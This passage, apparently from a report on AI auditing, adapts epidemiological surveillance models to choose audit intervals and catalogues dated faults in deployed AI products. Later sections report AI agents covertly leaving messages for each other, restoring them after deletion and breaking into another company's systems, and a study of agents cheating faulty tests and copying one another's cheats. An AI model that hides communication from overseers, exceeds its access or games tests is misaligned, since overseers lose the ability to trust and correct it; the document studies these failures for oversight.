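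Between the first case and the last, the number of participants needed rises from 20 to 674 with daily visits and from 420 to 969 with 21-day visits. The multiple therefore falls, even though clustering doesn't make infrequent visits more accurate. When some children are ill far more often than others, precision depends mostly on how many children are in the study, so daily visits to the same few add little precision.

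Infrequent visits are less suitable for counting new episodes than for measuring time ill. In a scenario with frequent, short episodes, Schmidt and colleagues compared four visits a year with 52, with each visit covering the previous seven days. Four visits required 2.1 times as many participants to measure time ill and 3.3 times as many to measure incidence.

Infrequent surveys are also unsuitable for explaining differences between individuals. *Estimating the Effect of Recurrent Infectious Diseases on Nutritional Status* (Schmidt, Genser and colleagues, 2011) reports a later simulation, which assumed that a child gains 25 grams less weight in a year for each extra percentage point of time ill. With few visits, the estimated effect was too close to zero because some children looked healthy when the visits had missed their illnesses. Getting within 10 percent of the true effect took 15 to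 30 visits a year, depending on how common the illness was and how long it lasted. For the same reason, an analyst who used quarterly audits to test whether the shops with the most faults lose the most customers would probably underestimate the effect.

A company with a single chatbot cannot average its results over many copies. Suppose the chatbot has four one-week faults in a year, so that it is faulty 8 percent of the time. Four checks at random times can only give an estimate of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and there is a 73 percent chance that all four are clean. Even a chatbot that was faulty 53 percent of the time would have a 5 percent chance of passing all four. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chatbot is faulty less than 5 percent of the time, the company would need 59 checks, all of them clean.

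### Faults in step with the audits

The D/T rule assumes that the timing of a fault is unrelated to the audit dates. Suppose instead that the retailer updates its price list every Sunday, and the chatbot quotes wrong prices all day until the update finishes. An auditor who checks the chatbot every 28 days always comes on the same day of the week. If that day is Sunday, the auditor finds the fault every time and may well think it is permanent; otherwise the auditor never finds it. The rule gives a chance of one in seven, which is correct as an average over all possible starting days but wrong for each of them.

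A 91-day quarter is also a whole number of weeks, so quarterly checks always fall on the same day of the week. With a 30-day interval, each check falls two days later in the week than the one before, so seven checks over six months cover every day of the week. Even then, an auditor who works only in office hours will never see a fault that occurs every night.

The same problem arises in measuring internet traffic. *Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (Paxson, 1998) warns that measurements at fixed intervals may capture only part of a repeating pattern if the two periods are equal or one is a multiple of the other. It recommends random intervals instead, drawn so that the time since the last measurement doesn't help predict the next one. Every moment is then equally likely to be checked. Each check has a one in seven chance of finding the Sunday fault, and 13 checks in a year have an 87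 percent chance of finding it at least once. The average number of finds is the same as with fixed intervals, just under two a year, but it no longer depends on the day of the first audit.

If random intervals average 28 days, about one in 20 will be longer than 84 days. A compromise is to pick one random day in each four-week block, which keeps every gap under eight weeks. Random dates are also harder to prepare for, which may matter. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that fine-particle pollution averaged 9 percent higher on unmonitored days at US sites with a published one-day-in-three schedule.

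AI models' performance may follow daily and weekly rhythms, but the evidence is weak. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, put the same physics question to a fixed version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, ten times every three hours for about three months. They report that daily and weekly rhythms account for 20 percent of the variation in its scores, with a peak-to-trough difference of 14 percent of the scale. They suggest that the provider may take shortcuts when its servers are busy, though they did not test this. However, they tested nearly 90 frequencies at a 5 percent significance threshold, and six passed, when four or five would have passed by chance. Their ten-answer averages also vary by about as much as expected if the time of day made no difference. Their advice to spread tests evenly over one or more full weeks is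 still sensible, because it protects against a weekly rhythm and takes little extra effort.

### Faults that come to light between audits

Cancer screening programmes can measure how much they miss by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening test and before the next test is due, usually because the patient has symptoms. In *What is the optimum interval between mammographic screening examinations?*, Tabár, Faberberg and colleagues (1987) analysed a Swedish trial of breast screening. They divided the number of interval cancers by the number expected without screening, which they estimated from a control group of women not invited to screening. The ratio is near zero if the last screening found nearly all the cancers that would otherwise have come to light since, and 100 percent if it made no difference to the number diagnosed.

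| Time since last screening | Ages 40–49 | Ages 50–69 |
|---|---|---|
| First year | about 40% | about 15% |
| Second year | about 70% | about 30% |
| Third year | too few cases | about 45% |

Tabár and colleagues concluded that screening every two years was enough for women over 50, but that women in their forties needed a more sensitive test every year.

They point out that the ratio depends on both the schedule and the sensitivity of the test. To separate the two, radiologists can check the last mammogram before the diagnosis for signs of the cancer. In *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, Kilburn-Toppin, Rothwell and colleagues (2026) did this for a British programme that screens women every three years. Of 723 cancers among 55,010 women, 260 were interval cancers, and half of those appeared in the third year. Among the invasive interval cancers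 that reviewers could classify, 87 percent had left no suspicious sign on the earlier mammogram, and 13 percent were visible in hindsight.

The split was very different in a Spanish programme. *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes* classifies only 48 percent of 1,012 interval cancers as true intervals, meaning that the earlier image showed no sign of cancer. In 40 percent, the earlier image showed either a cancer that the radiologists had missed or minimal signs of one. The remaining 11 percent were tumours that mammograms do not show. More frequent screening mainly helps with the true intervals, while detecting the others earlier requires a better test or more careful reading. The distinction isn't always clear, because dense breast tissue can hide a tumour that is already there. In the British programme, 72 percent of the interval cancers with a clean earlier mammogram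 were in women with dense breasts, compared with 41 percent of those visible in hindsight.

Auditors could calculate a similar ratio from the faults that users and staff report after a clean audit. They would also need the rate of reported faults in similar unaudited systems, or in the same systems before audits began. They could also keep a copy of each system from the day of its audit and rerun their tests on it whenever someone reports a fault. The rerun would not find the wrong refund terms, because nobody had loaded the outdated document by January. Auditors might have caught that fault with a shorter interval, but not with a better test.

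A company can also check how quickly the ratio rises after an audit. Breast screening reduces the number of cancers that come to light over the next year or two because many tumours grow for years before they cause symptoms. But correcting a one-week fault in January does not prevent another in February. For such faults, the ratio would return to about 100 percent within a week of the audit, unless the auditors had also removed an underlying cause. That pattern would mean the audits were doing almost nothing to reduce short faults.

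The ratio includes only faults that somebody notices. An untreated cancer will usually cause symptoms eventually, but a short fault can end unnoticed and so appear in neither the audit findings nor the reports. People may also delay reporting. In *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme*, the rate doubles from 0.55 per 1,000 women in the first year after screening to 1.13 in the second, but reaches only 1.22 in the third. The third-year rise may be small because some units screened women again before the three years were up, or because some women with symptoms waited for their next invitation instead of seeing a doctor. Employees who notice a fault in March might likewise leave it for the auditors to find in April.

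## Failures that spread between two audits

Repeated audits will eventually find a fault that spreads and never disappears, provided the test can detect it. The audit interval still matters because it determines how far the fault has spread by then. *Sampling for disease absence*, by Bourhis, Gottwald and colleagues, cites a study of foot-and-mouth disease in which detecting the disease 22 days after the first infection, instead of seven, meant culling 30 times as many animals.

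Suppose the assistants in the 2,000 shops share a folder of supplier notes. One assistant saves a harmful instruction there, and others read it and copy it into their own notes. The number of affected assistants grows at a rate of 10 percent a day (r = 0.1), so it doubles every week. Auditors who don't know about the instruction test 100 assistants at random, either every week or every four weeks.

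### A rule from plant disease

Plant health inspectors have the same problem when they check a sample of trees for a disease that may not have arrived yet. Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues (2015), in *Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen*, give a simple rule for how common the disease will be, on average, when inspectors first find it. They divide the growth rate by the sampling rate. With N samples every T days, that is

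r / (N/T) = rT/N

On any given day, inspectors are twice as likely to find a case when an outbreak is at 2 percent prevalence as when it is at 1 percent. But at 2 percent the outbreak is also growing twice as fast in absolute terms, so it gains its next tenth of a percentage point in half the time. The two effects cancel out, and the chance of detection is the same for every tenth of a point that prevalence rises. Prevalence at first detection therefore follows an exponential distribution. It is below 0.69 times the mean in half of outbreaks, and more than three times the mean in one outbreak in 20.

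Parnell and colleagues found that the rule agreed well with simulations of diseases spreading across a landscape and with data from real epidemics. In *A method of determining where to target surveillance efforts in heterogeneous epidemiological systems* (2017), Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues simulated a bacterial disease with a growth rate of 2 percent a day on a Florida citrus plantation where 800 trees were tested every month. The rule and the simulation both gave a mean prevalence of 0.07 percent at first detection.

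Real tests miss cases, and they cannot detect new ones immediately. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, add both problems to the rule. With a detection lag λ, the inspectors can find only the cases that began at least λ days ago, and total cases have since multiplied by e^(rλ). With a sensitivity s, N tests are worth only s × N perfect ones. Mean prevalence at first detection becomes

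r × e^(rλ) × T / (s × N)

If the harmful instruction takes five days to show in an assistant's behaviour and the auditors' test has a sensitivity of 80 percent, a failure reaches a mean of 1.4 percent of the copies with weekly audits, or 29 of the 2,000, and one failure in 20 spreads beyond 4.3 percent. With four-weekly audits, the formula gives a mean of 5.8 percent, or 115 copies, and one failure in 20 spreads beyond 17 percent.

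In *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance*, Wohl, Lee and colleagues (2023) consider a COVID-19 variant whose share of infections also grows at 10 percent a day. They calculate that a laboratory needs 196 sequences a week for a 95 percent chance of finding the variant before it causes 1 percent of infections. The rule gives a similar number, 210, assuming a perfect test and no lag.

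The growth rate, r, appears twice in the extended formula, so an error in it has a large effect. If the instruction spread at 20 percent a day instead of 10, the weekly figure would rise from 1.4 to 4.8 percent. Bourhis and colleagues point out that inspectors looking for a disease that has not arrived must take r from past outbreaks, possibly in other places or host species. AI auditors will often have no past outbreak to use.

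### When cases multiply between audits

The rule assumes continuous sampling, as if the auditors tested a few copies every day instead of 100 at once. This is a fair approximation for weekly audits, because the number of affected copies only doubles between them. When audits are four weeks apart, the number grows about 16-fold, so prevalence may be well below 1 percent at one audit and well above 5.8 percent at the next. The rule is then no longer reliable.

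A more accurate calculation goes through the audits one at a time. If a share d of the copies is detectably affected on the day of an audit, the probability that the audit finds none of them is

(1 − s × d)^N

The probability that a given audit is the first to find the failure is the probability that all earlier audits missed it, multiplied by the probability that this one finds it. The mean prevalence at first detection is the sum, over all audits, of this probability multiplied by the true prevalence on the day of that audit.

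Suppose ten copies are affected at the first four-weekly audit after the instruction appears. The number of affected copies grows more slowly later, as fewer unaffected copies remain.

| | Copies affected | Copies detectably affected | Chance that this audit is the first to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 0.5% | 0.3% | 22% |
| Second audit | 7.6% | 4.8% | 77% |
| Third audit | 58% | 45% | 1.6% |

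The mean is 6.9 percent for this starting date, but the failure could begin on any day between two audits, so the calculation has to cover every possible starting date. Mastin, Gottwald and colleagues (2020), in *Optimising risk-based surveillance for early detection of invasive plant pathogens*, average over the unknown starting date in this way to choose which citrus groves to inspect. For the shops, the average over all starting dates is about 8 percent, and one failure in 20 reaches nearly 30 percent. The formula gave 5.8 and 17 percent for these two figures.

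As long as prevalence stays low, the correction has a simple form. Writing x for rT, the true mean is larger than the rule's by a factor of

(e^x − 1)² / (x² × e^x)

This is 1.04 for the weekly audits and 1.85 for the four-weekly ones. The value of 1.85 would put the mean at 10.7 percent, but the slowdown in growth lowers it to about 8 percent. The rule is accurate to within about 10 percent if cases no more than triple between audits.

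The timing of the tests matters as well as their number. According to the rule, testing 25 copies every week is as good as testing 100 every four weeks, but the audit-by-audit calculation gives a mean of 5.5 percent for the weekly schedule and about 8 percent for the four-weekly one.

More frequent audits do not correct every weakness of the rule. Taylor's thesis, *Simple models for complicated epidemics*, tested the rule on simulated plant pests and found it least accurate for highly infectious pests that travel only short distances, when the gaps between surveys are long. At the shortest distances tested, even the version that allows for sensitivity was off by about 60 percent. A pest that moves only to neighbouring plants soon runs out of healthy neighbours, so its growth is not exponential for long. The same could happen to an instruction that passes only between the assistants of a single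 retail chain.

### What a clean audit rules out

Most audits for a particular spreading failure will find nothing, and the auditors then have to say how common the failure could still be. If a single sample of N outputs contains no failures, the upper limit on the failure's prevalence is approximately 3/N with 95 percent confidence, or 3 percent for a sample of 100. Allowing for the five-day lag and the 80 percent sensitivity raises this limit to 6.2 percent.

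Bourhis and colleagues show that a long series of clean audits does not lower this limit much if the failure spreads quickly, because any failure present today was much smaller at the earlier audits and therefore easy to miss. Each audit counts for less than the next by a factor of e^(rT). With weekly audits, all the previous clean audits together add about as much evidence as one more audit, and they halve the limit to 3.1 percent. With audits every four weeks, they add as much evidence as six or seven extra copies in the latest sample, and the limit is still 5.8 percent. A failure at that limit would reach about half of the copies by the next audit.

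### Early tests and cheap tests

A test that detects a failure sooner often costs more, so a company may have to choose between a few early tests and many late ones. Mastin and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of looking for *Phytophthora ramorum*, a microbe that attacks rhododendrons and larches in the UK:

| | Visual inspection | Portable test kit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per shrub, including the visit | £10 | £16 |
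| Sensitivity | 65% | 53% |
| Detection lag | 14 days | 3 days |

The cost of finding the disease before it exceeds a given prevalence is proportional to the cost per shrub, divided by the sensitivity and multiplied by e^(rλ), where r is the disease's growth rate and λ is the detection lag. If the lag is ignored, the kit is 1.96 times as expensive as visual inspection. The kit detects the disease 11 days earlier, but this saves little because the disease grows by only 0.33 percent a day and takes about seven months to double. Mastin and colleagues found that the kit was still 1.9 times as expensive when they included the lag.

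The kit becomes the cheaper choice when the disease grows by about 6 percent a day, which means it doubles in under 12 days. The harmful instruction spreads at 10 percent a day, so a delay of 11 days would make it about three times as widespread, and a test with the kit's costs and sensitivity would be about a third cheaper than the late test. A cheap check of its assistants' visible behaviour is therefore a reasonable choice for a company when failures spread slowly, but a poor one when they spread fast.

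When Mastin and colleagues simulated both methods with the same budget, prevalence at first detection was typically 1.9 times as high with the kit. But the ratio ranged from about 1/21 to 73 in individual pairs of outbreaks, so if a company tried each method on one failure, the result would depend mostly on chance.

If the lag is very long, looking for visible faults may be almost useless. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemiologically-based strategies for the detection of emerging plant pathogens*, studied *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that kills olive trees in southern Italy. Infections grow at 1.2 percent a day, and infected trees look healthy for about 313 days. By the time 10 percent of trees have symptoms, around 80 percent are infected. Multiplying 10 percent by e^(rλ) would give more than 400 percent, so this calculation has to allow for the slowdown in growth.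 Inspectors would need to check 10,384 trees and find no symptoms to be 90 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent are infected. With no lag, about 230 would be enough. An instruction that does nothing until a certain date would cause a similar problem for auditors who only watch how the assistants behave, but not for auditors who search the shared notes.

### Turkey farms and user complaints

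Companies also learn about failures from their users. *Evaluating Surveillance Strategies for the Early Detection of Low Pathogenicity Avian Influenza Infections* (Comin, Stegeman and colleagues, 2012) compared regular testing of poultry with the equivalent of user reports, in which a farmer notices that the birds are ill. The researchers used data from real epidemics to simulate outbreaks of a mild bird flu on Italian farms with 10,000 turkeys each. On an average farm, the number of infected birds would double every two or three days at first.

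In the standard programme, vets test ten birds a month from day 60 of the production cycle. All the programmes in the table allow for the possibility that the farmer notices the disease first. The last column shows the average number of other farms that each infected farm infects, if it stops being infectious on the day of detection. An epidemic can grow if this number is above one.

| | Infected farms found | Mean days to detection | Further farms infected |
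|---|---|---|---|
| Every 15 days | 74% | 31 | 0.53 |
| Monthly | 73% | 35 | 0.80 |
| Monthly, 30 birds | 81% | 35 | 0.62 |
| Every two months | 65% | 43 | 1.21 |
| Farmers' reports only | 26% | 22 | 1.48 |

Under passive surveillance alone, farmers noticed only a quarter of outbreaks, the ones that spread very quickly. They missed the rest, which is why this programme has the highest number of further infections. Its average detection time, 22 days, is the shortest because it includes only the outbreaks that farmers noticed.

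Comin and colleagues estimated that, on average, 56 percent of the birds had to be infected at the same time before anyone suspected the disease. They chose the threshold at which passive surveillance found as many outbreaks in their simulation as it had in reality, 24 of 96. A real farmer's suspicion also depends on the virus strain and on how alert the farmer is. Still, the estimate shows how far a mild infection can spread among birds that someone sees every day.

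User complaints probably have a threshold too, but it will vary greatly with the failure. A shop may hear within the hour that its assistant has started insulting customers, but customers may never complain about slightly worse product recommendations, even if all 2,000 copies make them. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for disease outbreaks. In its model, environmental sampling detected outbreaks faster than monitoring people's symptoms, but it lost this advantage when the disease was highly transmissible or caused obvious symptoms. Audits are therefore most useful for failures that users are unlikely to notice.

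The turkey simulations also separate the effects of sample size and frequency. Testing 30 birds instead of ten found more of the infected farms but did not find them sooner. Testing every 15 days instead of monthly, which meant five visits per production cycle instead of three, found hardly any more farms, but it found them four days earlier and prevented more infections elsewhere. The gain was only four days partly because both programmes start on day 60, so neither can detect an earlier infection before then.

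A prompt response mattered as much as the schedule. With monthly testing, the farm had to stop infecting others within two days of the positive sample to keep the number of further infections below one. With testing every 15 days, it had five days. Comin and colleagues consider two days unrealistic because the laboratory needs time to produce results, and they suggest that a quick, imperfect test may be better than a slow, accurate one.

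A delay after detection has the same effect as a detection lag. NAO (2024), a cost model from a project that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, multiplies total cases by e^(r × delay). If the auditors of the shops needed three weeks to report a harmful instruction and have it removed, the number of affected copies would grow up to eightfold. Weekly audits, which find the instruction at 1.4 percent on average, would then stop it at about 10 percent. NAO (2024) also calculates the sampling interval with the lowest cost. Faster growth shortens that interval. A longer delay does too, because the programme has to find the outbreak earlier to make up for the lost time. An audit team with a slow reporting process therefore has a reason to test more often.

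### Which AI failures have a growth rate

All of these calculations need a value for r, which many AI failures do not have. The retailer's wrong refund terms affected a single chatbot and could not spread. If 20 shops independently load outdated documents, the number of faulty copies rises, but no copy has affected another, so this is incidence and the growth formula does not apply.

For r to have its usual meaning, each affected agent, user or system must cause new cases at a fairly steady rate while most others are still unaffected. The harmful instruction in the shared notes meets this condition. A prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards might also meet it, if the people who learn the prompt pass it on. Some experiments have found that AI agents copy misconduct from one another, and this might meet the condition too. The growth rate r is then the number of new cases that each existing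 case causes per day, minus the share of existing cases that end per day.

A failure can also spread because a provider is gradually rolling out a faulty version. This growth follows the provider's schedule, so it may not be exponential. Suppose the provider moves 1 percent of the shops to the faulty version each day. With audits every four weeks, the first audit comes 14 days after the rollout starts on average. By then 14 percent of the shops have the faulty version, and a sample of 100 would almost certainly include some of them. A few audits come too early to detect the fault, which raises the mean share of shops affected at detection to about 15 percent. A shorter interval would lower that share, but a larger sample would barely change it. If the provider instead updates every shop overnight, all of them have the fault from the first day, and the audit interval affects only how long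 it lasts.

Unlike a plant inspector, the provider of a staged rollout knows which copies changed first and can test those. For other failures, an auditor may have to work out from the counts how they are growing. If 20 copies are affected in April and 40 in May, the failure may be doubling every month or gaining 20 copies a month. The June count would help to tell which, since doubling would give 80 and steady growth would give 60.

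## How long failures of deployed AI systems last

Companies rarely publish when a fault began and ended. The exceptions are mostly faults later traced to a single change, because the date of the change is also the date the fault began. Company post-mortems, news reports and one user's account from 2025 and 2026 give usable dates for 11 faults in AI products in public use.

### Eleven dated faults

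In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit it. On 28 April OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

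In August and September 2025, three faults overlapped in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long inputs. A routine change to load balancing between servers on 29 August greatly increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A compiler bug sometimes made a model discard its most probable next word.

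Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more failures, from spring 2026, in its coding assistant. In March the company lowered the default for how long the model thinks, because long waits made the program look frozen. Later that month it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. In April a new instruction to keep answers short made the model's code worse.

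The shortest failures were in Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X. In May 2025 someone changed its instructions without authorisation, and it answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this stopped within a few hours. In July an update brought back old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. According to an xAI statement quoted in Willison (2025), the company had noticed the replies that morning.

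The longest failures were at OpenAI. Its coding assistant Codex dropped some of the user's system settings whenever it started another program, which made some tools much slower. Fitch, the user who diagnosed this, dates it from a release on 1 October 2025 to a fix on 9 January 2026. OpenAI's models also developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to the training of a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The habit did little harm, but it is a rare example of a gradual, easily missed fault with a published history.

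| Fault | Began | First sign | Ended | Lasted | Share of use affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, "white genocide" | 14 May 2025 | Users, within hours | Within hours | Hours | Unknown |
| Grok, antisemitic replies | 7 July 2025 | xAI, next morning | 8 July | 16 hours | Unknown |
| Claude Code, short answers | 16 April 2026 | Anthropic, in a broader test | 20 April | 4 days | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, flattery | 24 April 2025 | Expert testers, before launch | 29 April | 5 days | All GPT-4o users in ChatGPT from 25 April |
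| Claude, stray characters | 25 August 2025 | Unclear | 2 September | 8 days | A small subset |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Users | 10 April | 15 days | Sessions once idle for over an hour |
| Claude, compiler bug | 25 August 2025 | Unclear | 12 September | 18 days | Unknown |
| Claude, routing error | 5 August 2025 | Users, early August | 4 September | 30 days | 0.8 to 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests |
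| Claude Code, less thinking | 4 March 2026 | Users, soon after | 7 April | 34 days | Most users |
| Codex, lost settings | 1 October 2025 | Unclear; a user diagnosed it on 8 January | 9 January 2026 | 100 days | Unknown |
| ChatGPT, goblins | November 2025 or earlier | Users and a safety researcher | Still present in April 2026 | 5 months or more | Mainly the Nerdy personality |

The median failure lasted 15 days, and nine of the 11 lasted less than five weeks. Some of the end dates depend on the model or platform. The stray characters lasted eight days in Sonnet 4 but only 56.5 hours in Opus 4.1, based on the times Willison quotes from Anthropic in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Anthropic says the routing error ended on 4 September, but the fix did not reach all of its own platforms until 16 September.

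### More audits or better tests

Running the same tests more often would not have found most of these faults, because the companies were already running those tests and the faults did not affect the results.

Before release, the GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's automated evaluations and an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch. The A/B test may even have favoured sycophancy, because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. OpenAI had also just added these ratings to the model's training. Running the same tests every day would probably not have caught the problem.

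Anthropic's evaluations missed the routing error for weeks, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The error was also hard to measure at first. If a normal request passes a test question 80 percent of the time and a misrouted one 60 percent, misrouting 0.8 percent of requests lowers the average pass rate by only 0.16 percentage points. An auditor would need about 490,000 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. If 16 percent of requests were misrouted, about 1,200 questions would be enough. An audit in mid-August would almost certainly have missed the error, while one on 31 August could have found it.

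The result would also have depended on the platform and account the auditor used. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. A server that had wrongly handled a user's request was likely to receive that user's follow-up requests too, so an auditor with a single account might have seen many bad answers or none.

OpenAI carried out something close to an audit during the Codex fault. In October 2025, after weeks of complaints, it assigned a team to find out whether Codex had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team ran evaluations on every version from 0.40 onwards. According to Fitch, the lost settings began with version 0.43, so the team tested versions with and without the fault. The team still did not find the fault, which lasted another ten weeks.

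The Claude Code faults got through testing for different reasons. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no drop in performance from the instruction to keep answers short, but a broader set of evaluations showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the lost reasoning, because it occurred only after someone had left a session idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic's tests had shown that the shorter thinking time slightly lowered performance, which the company accepted in exchange for speed until users objected.

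An audit for mentions of goblins would have needed to test ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did.

Frequency matters more for the Grok faults. In May 2025 a question about a baseball player's salary was enough to reveal the problem, but a test would have had to run every few hours to find it before the public did. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had circumvented its review process. An audit triggered by approved changes would therefore not have started, but a program that constantly compared the live instructions with the approved ones could have detected the change immediately.

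### From the first sign to the repair

Several faults lasted long after someone noticed them. Users complained about Claude from early August 2025, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month because the first complaints looked like normal variation. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change to the servers. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), first gives dates for the routing error on 9 September, after the company had deployed a fix.

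A more serious failure occurred during OpenAI's internal tests in 2026. AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation began leaving messages for one another, and some later broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May. One internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages or did not realise what they meant. Their repairs happened to delete the messages, but by 8 July the agents had found a new way to leave them. The alert that led to a full investigation came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

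A monthly audit might have shortened those 68 days, but the team's observation in late May had already given OpenAI the information such an audit would have provided. The company has since set clearer rules on who must act on a warning and who can stop a test.

### Cheating that passes between agents

None of the 11 public faults spread from one running system to another. The routing error grew 20-fold because of a server change, so it had no growth rate r in the epidemiological sense. The goblins did pass between generations of models, probably because OpenAI trained later models partly on text that earlier ones had written, but each step took months.

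Experiments suggest that other failures could spread much faster. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat to get a passing score. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. Among agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

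Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. Each of the other 191 could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. When the honest agents posted no warnings, 11 percent of the 191 cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent did three rounds later. The share that cheated grew at a rate of about 0.33 per round, which means it doubled about every two rounds.

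This can't be treated as the growth rate of an infection. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, but about 21 agents per network cheated in the first round, so most of them probably hadn't copied it. Some may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none cheated when the record was empty.

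The spread also depended on the task. The networks worked on two programming problems, and all 3,055 agents with the second problem followed the rule. The totals imply that these agents made up four of the 12 networks. Across the experiment, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and agents with none cheated 2 percent of the time, which is still good evidence of copying in the networks where cheating spread.

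The value of r also depends on the model. The network agents all used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When Claude Opus 5.5 was shown an accepted cheat in a shared record, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so r might be zero in a network of such agents.

The length of a round depends on how often agents read each other's work. A doubling every two rounds would take two hours if they read it hourly and two days if they read it daily. Even the slower rate is much faster than the weekly doubling assumed for the harmful instruction in the 2,000 shops.

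Detecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who saw the cheat afterwards copied it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest agents worked better in the networks, where the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 percent with warnings and 30 percent without them.

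Restarting the agents may also help. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat from the shared record stops the spread, though an auditor would probably try that first.

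### How quickly audit findings expire

An audit finding can also go out of date because the provider changes the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* measures this by repeating one audit over 13 months. In the audit, language models decided whether to invest, and how much, in start-ups that differed only in the founder's name and university. The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. By June 2026, providers had replaced two of them, and the hosting service used for the audit no longer offered a third in the same way.

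The fourth, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a preference for French names had disappeared. The nine measured effects together had changed significantly, although no single change was significant under the strictest test. Five weeks later the elite preference was 0.38, which suggests that this model's results are fairly stable over short periods. But over the same five weeks, Claude Fable 5.1's elite preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a larger change than GPT-4.1's over a year. These results do not support a single expiry date for all audits.

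General findings lasted longer than exact ones. All 16 runs, with models from five providers, favoured elite founders, but the size of the preference varied, and its form changed between two DeepSeek models. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

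Providers promise between zero and six months' notice before they retire a model. In the two cases where the study could compare promised and actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six.

Outsiders can now detect many unannounced changes cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent short requests every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model. They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens (words or parts of words) and looked for shifts. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15 percent of the total. Nearly all the changes affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be stable. When the researchers asked two of the providers about the changes, neither would give details, though one said it makes changes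 regularly.

Some providers do not reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works without them by using prompts for which two or more next tokens are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change in the model can then shift how often each token appears in repeated answers. This method has to find suitable prompts for each endpoint, whereas *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses the same prompts for every endpoint. An auditor can use either method to detect that a model has changed, but still has to repeat the audit to learn whether its findings hold.

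### Which faults leave a record

The median of 15 days applies only to faults that someone noticed, dated and wrote about. Six of the 11 faults come from Anthropic, perhaps only because it publishes more detail, though it says it usually shares less than it did about the three faults of 2025.

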